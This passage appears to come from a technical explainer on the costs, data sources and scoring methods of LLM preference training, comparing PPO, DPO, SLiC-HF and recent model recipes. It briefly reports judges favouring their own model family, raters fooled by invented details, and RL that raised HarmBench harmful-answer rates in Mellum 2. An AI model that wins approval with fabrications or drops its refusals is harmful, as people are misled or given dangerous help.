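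Shared pre-training can also produce a bias. Wang and colleagues found that proxies overrated completions from their own model family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations relative to proxies from other families. The bias already appeared in single samples, and neither best-of-n nor reinforcement learning increased it. It could distort a comparison between a Qwen policy and a Llama policy, but should matter less when a developer compares two training methods on the same base model.

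Two judges from Google's Gemma family, used as a partial check on the gold score, agreed with it on 85.4% and 86.4% of 444 test pairs. The two gold models agreed with each other on 91.4%. They may agree more often partly because they share errors, since both belong to the same series of reward models. The Gemma judges may also make more mistakes.

Human raters can catch differences that all the automatic judges miss. In RSO's summary experiment, they reversed the judges' ranking of direct training and relabelled samples. But some biases come from people. Fisch and colleagues' simulated judge learned its preference for longer summaries from human comparisons, and raters' preference for SLiC-HF over PPO disappeared once length was held constant. A human evaluation that doesn't control for length can therefore repeat the bias in the training pairs.

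Raters may also choose an answer that only appears correct. For example, invented details about a nonexistent law can convince someone who doesn't look it up. Wang and colleagues needed special questions to measure this fault because the ordinary prompts in UltraFeedback rarely contain a false premise or an unanswerable question. Questions whose correct answers are known can catch such errors even when the judge and the labeller share preferences.

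## Costs and published training recipes

Both procedures start from the same human-labeled preference pairs, so their labeling costs are the same, but they differ in the computing that follows. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) calls collecting the labels a key bottleneck with or without a reward model, and proposes a way to choose the most informative pairs when the budget covers only some of them.

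### Counting models, samples and scoring passes

Zhao and colleagues compare the computing resources that PPO and their own two procedures need on Reddit summaries. In the table, p is the number of parameters in the policy.

| | SLiC-HF on human pairs | SLiC-HF on relabelled samples | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra models | None | Ranking model | Reward model, value model, supervised policy |
| Completions sampled | None | 800,000 | 1 million |
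| Weights in memory while the policy trains | p | p | 4p |
| Parameters updated per step | p | p | 2p |
| Sampling and scoring run in parallel across | Not needed | The whole training set | One batch |

The 4p figure for PPO applies when the policy and the three extra models are the same size. SLiC-HF needs only p because its imitation term replaces the KL penalty and the ranking model is no longer needed once policy training starts. DPO needs 2p, or p if the developer computes the reference model's log-probabilities in advance.

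These figures count only the weights. Training with Adam, a common optimiser, also requires storing a gradient and two running averages for every trained parameter. SLiC-HF would then need 4p, and PPO, which trains both the policy and the value model, would need 10p. PPO would therefore use 2.5 times as much memory as SLiC-HF, instead of four times as much.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the number of samples. Its text describes eight samples for each of 123,169 prompts, or 985,352 completions, but its table lists 800,000. Elsewhere it puts the training set at 117,000 posts, which would make 936,000 completions. With either prompt count, the total is close to the million completions that PPO samples.

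A reward model scores each completion once, so it needs 985,352 passes. A tournament among eight summaries needs seven comparisons, or 862,183 in total. These comparisons take far more arithmetic than the sampling because the ranking model is 14.3 times the size of the policy. Suppose a post has 300 tokens, a summary has 50, and the arithmetic per token is proportional to model size. If the policy reads the post once and writes eight summaries, it processes 700 tokens. The ranking model reads the post and two summaries seven times, so it processes 2,800 tokens, each taking 14.3 times as much arithmetic. Ranking then takes about 57 times as much arithmetic as sampling. The difference in time is smaller because a model writes tokens one after another but can read them all at once.

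Direct training avoids both steps, although the table leaves out the cost of using the ranking model to choose its best checkpoint.

### Why a fixed policy is faster to sample from

The supervised policy stays fixed while it generates SLiC-HF's samples, so a developer can generate all 985,352 completions in parallel on as many machines as are available, then score them the same way. The eight samples for a post can also share one encoding of the post, which saves more computation when the prompts are long.

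PPO updates the policy after every batch, and the next batch has to come from the updated policy. In the summarisation work that Zhao and colleagues compare against, a batch had 512 completions, so a million completions take about 1,950 batches in sequence. If each batch took ten seconds to generate, sampling alone would take 5.4 hours. More machines can shorten the time for each batch, but the next batch still can't start until the policy has been updated.

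### When a reward model repays its cost

A developer pays for a reward model before it labels anything. Let F be the cost of training it, h the price of a human label and s the price of a label from the model. The model is the cheaper way to label N more pairs if

N > F / (h − s)

If training a ranking model costs $2,000, a human label $1 and a model label 1 cent (invented prices), using the model becomes cheaper than human labeling after about 2,020 pairs. At these prices, labeling all of SLiC-HF's tournament pairs would cost about $862,000 with human labels and about $10,600 with the ranking model, including its training. This calculation counts both kinds of label as equally useful, although only a human label adds information about what people prefer.

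The case for a reward model is stronger when a developer has many prompts without human comparisons or plans to train several policies. *GAW-PO* (2026) illustrates how repeated runs can share one-time computation. Its method first computes a set of scores for about 209,000 preference pairs, which takes about 63 GPU-hours. Each training run takes about 40 GPU-hours, and later runs can reuse the scores. Saved reward-model labels can also be reused with direct losses, until the policy has moved too far from the labeled completions.

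A reward model can also be much larger than the policy. SLiC-HF's ranking model ranks responses before the policy trains, so it takes up no memory during training. If PPO used a reward model and a value model of that size, its four models would need about 31p instead of 4p.

Training directly on preference pairs is likely to cost less than training on reward-model scores when the developer has a single small policy and an existing set of pairs. Using a public reward model such as ArmoRM removes the cost of training one, but the developer still has to check its accuracy on the policy's own completions.

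### Reward models, judges and programmatic checks

Many recent recipes get some or all of their scores from sources other than a trained reward model, such as language-model judges and programmatic checks. A language-model judge is a general model that grades answers according to written instructions, without training on the developer's preference pairs. A programmatic check uses a program to test an answer, for example by running code or comparing a number with the known solution.

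| Source of the score | What it requires in advance | Cost per answer | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reward model | Preference pairs and a training run | One pass through the model | Overrates features that often won in the pairs |
| Language-model judge | A capable model and grading instructions | A pass through a model that is often larger than the policy | Favours long answers and answers like its own |
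| Programmatic check | Tests, a known answer or a format rule for each prompt | Running a program | Ignores everything outside the check |

Lambert describes the biases listed for judges in GPT-4 and similar models. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO and related methods now contain answers from several models, rated by a leading model acting as a judge. A developer who downloads such a dataset doesn't train a reward model, but the labels still contain the judge's errors.

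### From Llama 2 to Olmo 3

Meta first trained its Llama 2 chat models (2023) to imitate the best of their own samples, as scored by a reward model, and then trained them with PPO. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta still used a reward model to select samples but replaced PPO with DPO. Tülu 3 (November 2024) also used DPO. Its developers collected completions from a pool of models that included the one they were training, and Lambert writes that datasets of this period showed the need for such on-policy completions.

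Two open models released in 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained with a different approach called delta learning, based on the idea that the difference in quality between two completions matters more than which models generated them. For both, the preferred answers came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. These pairs need no human judge or scorer, because the developer assumes that the larger model's answer is better. That assumption will sometimes be wrong, but it should usually hold given such a large difference in ability. The labels are very cheap, but the method uses only off-policy completions, so it lacks the benefits of sampling from the policy.

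The Olmo 3 developers also published their training times, which Lambert quotes. For their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, testing a range of learning rates with DPO took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per run, or at most 1,152 GPU-hours per run. After the first release, they continued the model's reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. These figures aren't a direct comparison of the algorithms, because the reinforcement learning used programmatic checks on long reasoning answers and the DPO figure excludes generating the preference pairs.

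Lambert estimates that developing a recipe can take 10 to 100 times as much computing as the last few training runs, and the Tülu 3 team ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on models of about 7 billion parameters. This favours DPO, which lets a team change the data and retrain quickly. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning still performs slightly better, and expects investment in reasoning models to make it more robust for preference training too.

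### Ministral 3 combines all three kinds of score

*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mistral AI trained models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each size has an instruct version for direct answers and a reasoning version. Both go through online DPO, with labels from a pairwise reward model.

Mistral uses the reward model's probabilities as soft labels. It calibrates them by adjusting the reward model's temperature, a divisor applied to its raw scores. Mistral also rescales the loss to make it depend less on the choice of β.

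A programmatic rule corrects endless loops by automatically marking any answer stuck in one as the loser, regardless of its reward-model score. This works because the answers are sampled from the current policy, whereas old completions from other models wouldn't show the policy's own loops.

The developers first train the reasoning models in two stages of GRPO. One uses mathematics, code and visual problems. The other covers general chat and instructions, and a language-model judge checks each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt. An answer that meets four of five criteria gets a reward of 0.8. The last stage is online DPO, where the developers remove the model's reasoning before the reward model scores the answer, so only the final text affects the label.

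Mistral found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than both supervised fine-tuning and offline DPO, but its report gives no figures for this comparison. For the reasoning models, adding online DPO after GRPO greatly improved chat benchmark scores at 8 and 14 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model did not improve significantly on public benchmarks, but Mistral released the online DPO version because it did better in internal human evaluations.

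A separate experiment suggests that preference training can also be worth its cost because it makes a model a better teacher. The small models imitate a larger teacher during supervised fine-tuning. They always did substantially better when that teacher was preference-trained than when it had only had supervised fine-tuning, and they kept part of the advantage after their own preference training.

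### OffSeeker replaces online reinforcement learning with one round of sampling

In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train an 8-billion-parameter model to answer difficult questions by searching the web. After supervised fine-tuning, the model writes several trajectories per question, each a series of searches, page visits and reasoning steps that ends in an answer. A language-model judge scores the trajectories for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The researchers pair each of the two best with each of the two worst, making four pairs per question. They then drop any pair with equal scores, which leaves about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

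The procedure is close to SLiC-HF's, with a judge in place of a trained ranking model.

Sampling once matters more for a search agent, because every trajectory requires paid services and time to load web pages. When Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO on a supervised 8-billion-parameter model, 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs, for a total of 1,070 to 1,600 GPU-hours.

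They list the search cost of their own training as zero, which is true only of the DPO runs. Each question gives at most four pairs and needs at least four trajectories, so 21,000 pairs require at least 21,000 trajectories. The GRPO run used about seven searches per trajectory, and the cost estimates for other projects assume 15. At $1 per thousand searches, sampling the pairs would cost at least $150 to $315, about as much as the 50 GRPO steps. The supervised trajectories need searches too. The savings come from reuse, since developers can use the same trajectories in any number of training runs and others can download them.

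The table compares the results with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, supervised | OffSeeker, after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, text only | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
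| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score, by 2.2 points on average, and also helped models with 4 and 14 billion parameters. The gains are modest. The text-only part of GAIA has 103 questions, so the 3.9-point gain there is four more correct answers. OffSeeker and WebExplorer each lead on three benchmarks, but they were trained on different data.

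Gains from online reinforcement learning vary widely among the other agents that Zhou and colleagues list. It raised the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 from 28.3 to 44.1 on BrowseComp-ZH, but DeepDive-9B fell slightly, from 15.7 to 15.1. OffSeeker is good evidence that judge-labelled pairs can improve a supervised agent at low cost. Its evidence that online training is unnecessary is weaker, because the GRPO run was a short test of costs and did not produce a fully trained competitor from the same starting point.

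### Mellum 2 avoids a trained reward model

Mellum 2 is a programming model from the software company JetBrains that uses 2.5 billion of its 12 billion parameters for each token. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) write that they chose not to train a reward model in order to avoid noise. They write that every training prompt has an unambiguous programmatic check, so errors in a learned reward can't dominate the training signal.

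The checks include unit tests for code, symbolic comparison for mathematics and format rules for structured output. They can give graded scores as well as a pass or a fail. For example, a coding answer's reward can be the share of tests it passes. The system also uses a language-model judge for free-form answers, so errors from a learned model can still affect some rewards.

The policy generates 16 answers for every prompt. If all 16 get the same reward, GRPO can't learn from them, so the system discards the group. To make up for these discards, it samples about 1.5 times as many answers as it needs. The instruct model trained for 500 steps with 4,096 answers per step, so it generated about 3 million answers and trained on about 2 million.

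This design also removes most of PPO's extra models. GRPO has no value model, the developers need no reference model because they use no KL penalty, and the checks replace the reward model. The training machines hold only p, as in SLiC-HF, although a larger group of machines holds more copies of the policy to write the answers. Training and sampling run at the same time, which reduces the waiting that slows PPO but makes the data slightly off-policy, since answers can be up to two steps old.

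| Benchmark | Instruct, supervised | Instruct, after RL | Thinking, supervised | Thinking, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3, tool use | 43.1 | 66.3 | 60.5 | 69.4 |
| AIME, mathematics | 29.9 | 41.7 | 20.0 | 58.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 30.9 | 37.2 | 75.1 | 69.9 |
| JetBrains's own pairwise test | 66.7 | 68.1 | 64.4 | 69.5 |
| HarmBench, harmful answers | 8.4 | 23.1 | 12.2 | 20.6 |

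Reinforcement learning greatly improved tool use and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. The rate of harmful answers rose in both versions, and nearly tripled in the instruct model. Kojic and colleagues attribute the increase to preference optimisation, which is known to weaken refusals, but this stage used no preference pairs. A simpler explanation is that none of the six kinds of training task concerned safety, so refusing a harmful request earned no reward, and no KL penalty kept the policy close to its earlier behaviour. The developers tested neither explanation.

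An accurate check can also miss faults in answers it marks correct. In an early run, the instruct model began to write long passages of doubt and self-correction, although it was meant to reply briefly. The developers added a penalty for words such as "wait" and "hmm" in correct answers, and the average number of these words per mathematical answer fell from 7.3 to 0.6.

The report doesn't include a run with a trained reward model, so it doesn't show how much noise the programmatic checks avoided. Its recipe is also hard to apply to summaries or advice, where no program can determine which of two answers is better.
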